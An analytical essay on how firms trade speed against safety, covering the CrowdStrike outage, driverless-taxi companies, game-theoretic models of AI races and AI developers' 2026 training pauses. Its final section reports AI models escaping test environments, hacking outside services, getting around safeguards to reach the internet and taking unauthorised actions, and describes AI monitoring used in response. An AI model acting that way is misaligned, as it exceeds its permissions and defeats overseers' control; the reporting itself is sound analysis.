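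CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once. Sending it to 1% of the machines first and waiting two hours might have limited the crashes to about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The remaining machines would have received protection against new attacks two hours later, a delay that matters in security software but would have done much less harm than the outage. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases afterward.

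Few customers left CrowdStrike. Its gross retention rate, the share of subscription revenue it keeps from existing customers before counting extra sales to them, stayed at about 97%. To replace security software, a customer has to install a new program on every machine and train staff to use it, and a mistake could leave the customer open to attack. CrowdStrike also gave customers extra products for free, and the retention rate doesn't include the cost of doing so.

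The outage did more harm to new business. In the two quarters after July, CrowdStrike added $377 million in annual subscription revenue, about 25% less than the $505 million it added in the same period a year earlier. By the autumn of 2025, it was adding more than before the outage. Its shares fell by more than a third within weeks of the outage but recovered within months.

In the quarter after the outage, CrowdStrike recorded about $34 million in related costs. Delta Air Lines says that it alone lost $500 million and has sued for compensation, while CrowdStrike says their contract limits what it owes. When customers find it hard to leave, a company loses less business after an accident and so has less financial reason to prevent one.

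### Whether faster teams have more failures

A research programme called DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), now part of Google, argues that software teams do not have to choose between speed and stability. Since 2014 it has surveyed tens of thousands of people who work on software. It asks how often their team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of releases cause failures that need urgent repair, and how quickly the team recovers. It then groups teams with similar answers.

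In DORA's 2019 report, the best-performing group of software teams released changes 208 times as often as the worst, had one-seventh the failure rate and recovered from failures 2,604 times faster. DORA attributes these results to fast teams making small changes and testing them automatically, which makes faults easier to find and reverse.

A team can have a lower failure rate per release and still have more failures in total. A team that releases 208 times as often as another, with one-seventh the failure rate, has about 30 times as many failures. But it recovers so quickly that its product is down for only about 1% as long. That is an excellent result for an online shop, where the harm depends mostly on downtime, but it would be a terrible one for a product that can kill someone each time it fails.

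The surveys are also weak evidence that speed causes stability. DORA recruits volunteers partly by asking people to share the survey, and the same person reports both the team's speed and its failures. Good management and good engineers may improve both. Speed and stability also don't always go together. In 2024, the second-fastest group reported failures in 20% of its releases, twice the rate of the next-fastest group. The 2025 survey found that teams using more AI released more software but with less stability.

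Still, the findings suggest that testing doesn't have to slow a company down. An automated test that runs in ten minutes on every change barely delays a release and can save days of repairs.

### The race to build driverless taxis

Driverless cars combine software that engineers can patch overnight with accidents that nobody can reverse. Four American companies took different approaches to testing them.

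| Company | Work began | First public rides with no staff in the car | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | 2020, in Phoenix | More than 400,000 paid rides a week |
| Cruise | 2013 | 2022, in San Francisco | Closed its taxi business |
| Tesla | About 2014 | 2026, in Austin | A small taxi service, and about a million users of its driver-assistance software |
| Uber | 2015 | None | Sold its project in 2020 and now offers other companies' driverless cars |

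Waymo, which began as a Google project, gave up a chance of early sales for safety reasons. Around 2013 it stopped developing a motorway system that a human driver had to supervise. In 2017 its chief executive, John Krafcik, said that cameras had shown employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones while testing the system. Waymo decided to build only cars that needed no driver, which took much longer. It started a paid service in Phoenix in December 2018 with staff in most cars, and opened rides without staff to the public nearly two years later.

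Tesla began selling Autopilot, a supervised driving system, in 2015. Its customers pay for the software and provide data to improve it, but the driver remains responsible for the car. This moves much of the cost of a failure from Tesla to its customers. But in August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot.

#### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

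On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software did not account for pedestrians away from crossings and never correctly identified her. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it and Uber's own software would not interfere with each other. The employee who was supposed to take over was watching a television programme on her phone.

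Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one about five months earlier. It was also under pressure to catch up. The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles. Companies counted these interventions differently, but a gap that large suggests Uber was far behind.

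After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. Investors still valued the project at $7.25 billion in April 2019, so the crash alone did not end it. In December 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand for its rides, Uber handed the project to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash delayed the project and damaged trust in Uber, but Uber might have sold the project anyway because it was losing money and had little prospect of overtaking Waymo.

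#### Cruise and the crash in San Francisco

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco for more than a year. It began charging for driverless rides there in June 2022, and Waymo could not do so until August 2023, when California allowed both companies to charge for rides at any time of day.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. At first, Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had withheld information. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November.

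GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident had made both problems worse, because Waymo expanded while Cruise's cars were off the road. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 10,000 a week in spring 2023 to 100,000 in August 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025.

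More testing could have been worthwhile for Cruise even if it only slightly reduced the risk of losing the business. GM lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, or $225 million a month. If the business was worth $10 billion, a third of what investors had valued it at in 2021, a month's delay would have paid for itself if it cut that risk by about 2.3 percentage points. Being open with regulators would have caused no delay and might have saved the company's permits.

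California did not suspend Waymo, and passengers kept using it. As with statins after Baycol, people could tell that one company's fault did not extend to its rival. Waymo also had its own safety record. A 2025 study, mostly by Waymo staff, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same places. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some of them drove past stopped school buses.

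#### Why Waymo leads

By February 2026 Waymo was operating in six US metropolitan areas, and that month it opened its service to some riders in four more cities. It helped that Waymo had started four years before Cruise and six years before Uber, but Cruise still overtook it in San Francisco.

Money also helped Waymo, mainly by letting it wait. Its parent company, Alphabet, could pay for more than a decade of research from its advertising profits, while Uber was losing money on its main business. But money does not explain why Waymo outlasted Cruise, which spent more than $10 billion and had the backing of one of the world's largest carmakers.

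Caution is a better explanation for that difference, though luck may have played a part. The crash that ruined Cruise began with a human driver's mistake, and a Waymo car could have been in the same place. Waymo's slower expansion gave it fewer chances to have such an accident and more time to correct faults, but only a company with patient owners could have afforded that pace. A start-up on the same timetable would probably have run out of money before it carried its first passenger.

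Tesla may still gain more from its approach. Its cars are cheaper because they rely on cameras, without the laser sensors that Waymo also uses, and it built more than 1.6 million cars in 2025. If its software becomes safe enough to drive without supervision, Tesla could put more taxis on the road in a week than Waymo had in its fleet at the end of that year.

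## Models in which one developer's accident harms all

When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise lost its permits and Waymo kept expanding. Some AI researchers fear a much larger accident, such as people losing control of a highly capable system, that would harm everyone, including every developer. A careful company could not win customers from the rival that caused such an accident, because both would suffer equally.

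Suppose two firms are each worth $100 billion, and each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that makes both worthless. A firm can cut its own chance to 2% by spending $10 billion on safety.

| | Careful firm's expected value | Hasty firm's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither takes care | – | $81.0 billion |
| One takes care | $78.2 billion | $88.2 billion |
| Both take care | $86.0 billion | – |

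A firm that takes care alone pays the full $10 billion for safety that is worth $7.2 billion to each firm, and it still faces the 10% chance that its rival causes the disaster. Each firm does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both took care. With these figures the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, but only because safety is expensive. If it cost $5 billion, each firm would take care even if the other did not.

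*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not restrain a race to AGI. The harm appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, leaving only the fear of being beaten. This holds if the technology is equally dangerous whoever builds it and whenever they do. But a developer that can reduce the danger by taking care or waiting still has some reason to do so.

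### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

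A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to them all. At e = 0, teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut brings in es × ε/μ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams therefore stop cutting when

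es/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en),

and they choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of a disaster is 1 − s. The table gives this chance for μ = 2, along with the results when teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
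| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and lower enmity never increases it. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

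If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and still wins. In this model, the most capable team never loses its place through caution, because it takes only as much care as its lead allows.

### When a laggard takes risks

A wider lead always makes that race safer, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that it can make other races more dangerous. They model two states whose knowledge of a technology advances by chance through three levels. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of disaster. At the third level, the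 technology is safe.

Whether a state that is behind will gamble depends on its enmity towards the leader and on how likely the gamble is to work. A simplified calculation shows why. Count winning as 0, losing as −e and a disaster as −1. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise it loses as before. Deploying is better when

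e > d / (w + d).

If gambling carries a 10% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the laggard gambles when e is above 0.25. If the chance of winning is only 5%, it gambles only when e is above 0.67.

The most dangerous rival is therefore a bitter one that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can deploy something equally powerful more safely. A rival that is only moderately hostile, or that has little chance of winning, waits while it is behind, and the danger rises if it catches up. A capable rival that is behind can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may hurry to win before the rival causes a disaster.

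*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports similar behaviour among people, although in that game an accident harmed only the player who caused it. Stafford and colleagues also found that their main results hold when most of the harm falls on the state that deployed the technology, except that the leader no longer has a reason to hurry to prevent its rival's accident.

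Making a technology safer can also increase the danger, because states then become willing to use it sooner. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, a state that is behind waits, and above about 20% the leader waits too. A small improvement that lowers the risk per attempt from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements make the race safer, since both states are already deploying everything they can.

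### Whether rivals should know each other's strength

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also cuts safety. But if teams already know their own capability, knowing their rivals' as well can make disaster less likely. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities.

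These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version with two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher has a 55% chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88% chance when m is 20.

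Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, meaning that luck matters less, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. The effect of openness also depends on m. In one example with high enmity, states that know each other's capabilities are in a more dangerous race than states that know only their own if m is above about 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that point, openness is safer because it stops weak states from taking risks in a race they are unlikely to win.

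The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can make a rival hurry. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by revealing its true strength. Their argument is plausible, but they chose the case to illustrate the model, so it doesn't test the model.

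They also considered races in which the loser's trials could cause a disaster before the winner finishes. Each state then benefits less from its own care, since part of the danger comes from its rival. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, their safety level can fall by half when the winner and loser contribute equally to the danger.

### The number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that danger rises with the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

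With enough firms, each expects to lose money by racing but would expect to lose more by quitting. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $50 billion. Otherwise, AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it. With four equal firms, each has a 20% chance of building AGI successfully, so it expects to gain $20 billion − $10 billion = $10 billion. With ten firms, each expects to lose $2 billion. But a firm that quits would expect to lose $10 billion, because the other nine would carry on. This example keeps the risk of catastrophe constant, but in the model it also rises with the number of firms.

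Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, AGI becomes safer, because firms that expect to gain from it put some of the extra resources into safety. Once there are so many firms that they expect to lose from AGI, extra resources make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with only a few developers.

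A firm can profit by committing to go slower if this leads its rivals to slow down too. The commitment has to be binding, because once its rivals slowed down, the firm would gain by speeding up again. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita used the model to explain why AI companies might sincerely ask for regulation. They may want common rules because these would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

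### Racing or pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed during the race, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1, and determines how capable AI can be without danger. If the more capable firm goes beyond that limit, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing along the limit at speed g.

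A firm's profit grows by a rate α for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks by a smaller rate β for each unit its rival adds. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β a year. If both pace, it grows at g(α − β). Suppose the chance of disaster beyond the limit is a constant λ a year, and r is the discount rate. For two firms that start level and exactly at the limit, the value of each path, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is

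both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Racing makes profits grow by 4% a year instead of 2%, so it is worthwhile only if the danger is below 2% a year.

This calculation compares two joint outcomes, but neither firm can choose one by itself, so a firm that slows down has to consider what its rival will do. Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. If a firm paces while its rival races, its profit shrinks by 1% a year, compared with growth of 4% if both race. Slowing alone therefore reduces its growth by five percentage points, or (1 − g)α, while slowing together reduces each firm's growth by only two. The three-point difference is due to the rival pulling ahead.

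| Danger per year | What firms may do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Race |
| 2% to 5% | Race or pace |
| Above 5% | Pace |

Fudenberg and Koh show that 2% is also the lowest danger at which pacing can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it. For example, each firm might pace as long as the other does, and race if the other ever stops. But until the danger exceeds 5%, a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does best to race too, so passing 2% does not guarantee pacing. Above 5%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival never does.

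A leader can still lose its position by pacing. In the main pacing equilibrium, the leader slows or pauses while the firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader accepts this because it expects both firms to pace afterwards, and it values a safe future more than its lead.

Firms also won't wait indefinitely for safety knowledge to catch up. With a danger of 3% a year and a discount rate of 10%, two level firms that are already beyond the limit would pause only if catching up took no more than about 2.6 years. Otherwise, they would keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall from 2% and 5% to 0.8% and 2%.

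### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often use models internally before they release them. A firm whose progress stays hidden for a time L can race for that long before its rival notices. This gives it a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races in response. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if L is short enough.

How short the lag must be depends heavily on the danger. With the same figures, firms can tolerate a lag of almost five years if the danger is 3% a year, but only about five months if it is 2.1%. If the danger is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. But with any lag at all, racing by both firms also remains an equilibrium in a weaker sense, however great the danger. If the firms are tied, neither gains by slowing down alone, because its rival would take the lead and the danger depends on the more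 capable firm.

Outside evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. A careful company might therefore gain by giving them access, if its rival did the same and then had less reason to fear a secret race.

### One careful laboratory among three

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan measures, in months, the loss from slowing down. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

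| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is an assumption, and Gan set the value of a head start to match it. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule would allow a research share of 0.72%, and takeoff would last about 48 months. If takeoff at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, no value of a head start would produce the assumed 50% research share.

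The payoffs also leave out what laboratories earn from customers during takeoff, and the model has no foreign rivals. Its 69-month figure is therefore not a forecast or a recommended delay.

A laboratory that uses less computing power for research arrives later, but not in proportion. Available computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the power used. If x is the research share, the length of takeoff in months is

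12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)).

Halving x from 50% to 25% lengthens takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months, because the slower laboratory does its later research with more computers.

With the same figures, if one laboratory halves its research share while its rivals keep theirs at 50%, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to 27%. The lower odds and the later arrival together reduce the value of its position by about 11%. But the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 25% to about 28%, so the laboratory ends up only about 1% worse off, while each of its rivals is about 16% better off.

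More extreme restraint leaves a laboratory at a much greater disadvantage. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The laboratory arrives about four years after them and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Gan explains the gap by comparing how much safety each month of delay must buy. The measure is the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole takeoff, which is about 1.39 at full speed. Under a common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this total by 0.0025, enough to offset discounting. A racing laboratory accepts the month only if the fall is at least

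Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The Nr term is three times the discount rate because each laboratory takes into account only a third of the danger it creates. The rest, about nine-tenths of the total, comes from the chance of taking the prize from a rival.

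#### The White House Accord

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up.

The accord could still reduce the danger if it led to more safety research. If every laboratory raised its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by putting 75% of their computing power into research. With the same amount of safety work under a common rule, the chance would be 4%. The model cannot show whether the audits would find real problems or change what laboratories do about them.

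### Where the models disagree

| Model | Competitors | What each chooses | Can they change course during the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | Level of safety | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | Level of safety | No |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two states, or more in an extension | When to deploy, and which version | Yes |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number of firms | Split between speed and safety | No |
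| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Speed | Yes |
| Gan | Usually three laboratories | Share of computing power for research | No |

The models differ on whether rivals slow down when one firm does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to if the firm convincingly commits to slowing down. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory keeps without it when there are three laboratories, or more than eight times when there are four. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. A company therefore cannot count on its own restraint to slow the others.

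The models also reach different conclusions about openness, mainly because they differ on whether developers can respond to what they learn. In the models where each team chooses its safety level once, learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to choose less safety. When firms can keep adjusting their speed, openness lets each make its restraint depend on the other's. Publishing research has a different effect. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real releases are delayed and incomplete, so some of the race would remain.

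Better safety research helps in all of these models if developers do not respond by taking more risks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it makes pacing more attractive. But it leads some states to deploy sooner in the model by Stafford and colleagues. In Gan's model, it leads laboratories to race faster, which cancels about 26% to 34% of the benefit.

Several of the models probably overstate how far a careful developer falls behind, because in them more safety always means less speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. A laboratory that can test an AI system during training, or automate its tests, could raise its safety while losing much less of its score. Even a team with a small lead could then be careful and still stay ahead.

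## What delays and pauses have done to AI companies

AI companies have withheld finished models, stopped training runs and put off starting new ones, sometimes by choice and sometimes after an accident. Most that did so are still near the front of the race, but it is hard to tell how much further ahead they would have been without the delays.

### Models held back before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It then released larger versions, ending with the full model in November. By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They gained no market position from it, because there was hardly a market for such models yet. OpenAI had no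 product sales to lose, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July.

Google had a working chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not release it. Its managers worried about false and offensive answers, and told staff in December 2022 that such errors would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. The rush also hurt Google's parent company, Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after people noticed an error in Bard's first advertisement.

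Caution was only part of Google's reason for waiting. The replacement effect also gave it a reason to go slowly, because a chatbot that gave people direct answers threatened the search advertising that brought in most of its money. Google lost some of its best staff by waiting. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on the chatbot, left in 2021 because Google would not release it. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology of the company they had founded and to hire them back.

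Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what the public could already use.

ChatGPT still led the consumer market in late 2025, with about 800 million weekly users. Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, a count that includes people who don't use the app every week. But Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from half in 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic's share was 40%.

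Google and Anthropic may therefore have given up a lasting advantage with consumers, but Anthropic still overtook OpenAI among businesses despite its late start. Nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI.

### The delays of 2026

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The delays of 2026 affected different stages, and some affected only the release.

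| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Did an incident force it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Use by selected partners, and sales of weaker models | No |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of RL on its newest models, its largest planned run, and much research on its Astra models | Smaller runs, tests and work on products | Partly |
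| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Some other training | Yes |
| OpenAI, from September 20 | RL and internal use of its most advanced models, with training stopped for 11 days | Sales of released models | Yes |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI cited security concerns |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Sales of existing models | No |

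### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave access to a group of large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months.

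Anthropic still had other models to sell, and it released a weaker one, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. Yet in April, about 34% of the businesses that use Ramp, a payments company, paid for Anthropic's models and about 32% paid for OpenAI's, the first month in which Anthropic led. Withholding its best model did not stop Anthropic from gaining customers, though it might have gained more with Mythos on sale.

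Safety may not account for all four months of the delay either. Anthropic was short of computing power that spring, and it charged partners five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its best public model. Few customers would have paid that price for everyday work, and at a lower price Anthropic might not have had the capacity to serve everyone who wanted it. So the case only partly passes the first check, that safety work caused the delay.

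### OpenAI's August slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, so it slowed the release. Astra had played no part in the July hack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously slowed the release of one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

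OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, is the fullest account of what stopped. Right after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code "fairly quickly" and then checked each project before letting it resume. It stopped RL for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Safety research moved to the new, more secure systems first, so capabilities research probably waited longest.

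OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It was most precise about monitoring. Other AI systems now watch its models for signs of break-ins or data theft, and use about 20% as much computing power as the work they watch. If OpenAI's total computing power stays the same, ten weeks of monitored work would take twelve. Unlike the two-week pause, this extra computing continues for as long as the monitoring does.

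The slowdown delayed Astra by at most four weeks, not counting any time lost in July. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*), 27 days after it decided to slow down. It had not published an earlier planned date, so the delay could have been much shorter.

OpenAI could not have served all the customers an earlier launch would have attracted. Eight days after the announcement, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Like Airbus during the grounding of the 737 MAX, OpenAI had more customers than it could supply. Launching earlier would have brought in some money sooner, but it would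 probably have brought on the shortage sooner too.

### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's new defences failed about a month after it described them. Over the weekend of September 19, its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. An internal model had got around the safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped the training on September 20 for 11 days. On October 23 it said it had resumed RL and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

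The second halt is an example of the rework that can follow when a company does too little safety work the first time. If better security in August would have prevented the September escape, OpenAI would have saved time by spending up to 11 more days on it, assuming somebody could have found the weakness in that time. Once the model had escaped, OpenAI had to either stop or risk another break-in, and it could not reasonably have carried on. Comparing it with a company that kept training at full speed would therefore exaggerate how far the halt set it back.

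In late September OpenAI also held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up. GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old, stayed on sale. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, so it went without an upgrade for at most a little over two months. In that time the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

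### Anthropic's two pauses in training

The day after OpenAI described its August slowdown, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. It stopped after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

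Outsiders can therefore miss a pause while it is happening. If Anthropic had already stopped by mid-August, OpenAI may have thought it was losing ground to a rival that had also stopped training. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms find it hard to slow down together when they are late to notice each other's speed. Here the hidden action was a pause rather than a secret race, but it would have made slowing down seem more damaging to OpenAI's position than it was.

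Anthropic's second pause was voluntary. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make it work). He wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

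A later start to pretraining does not necessarily mean a later release. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use its computers for the later stages of their training, in which case the pause might have been part of the normal cycle. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it. Even if the pause is genuine, Anthropic could recover some of the six weeks if better security and alignment work now avoids repairs later. But moving 100 people to safety work could slow capabilities research well beyond January.

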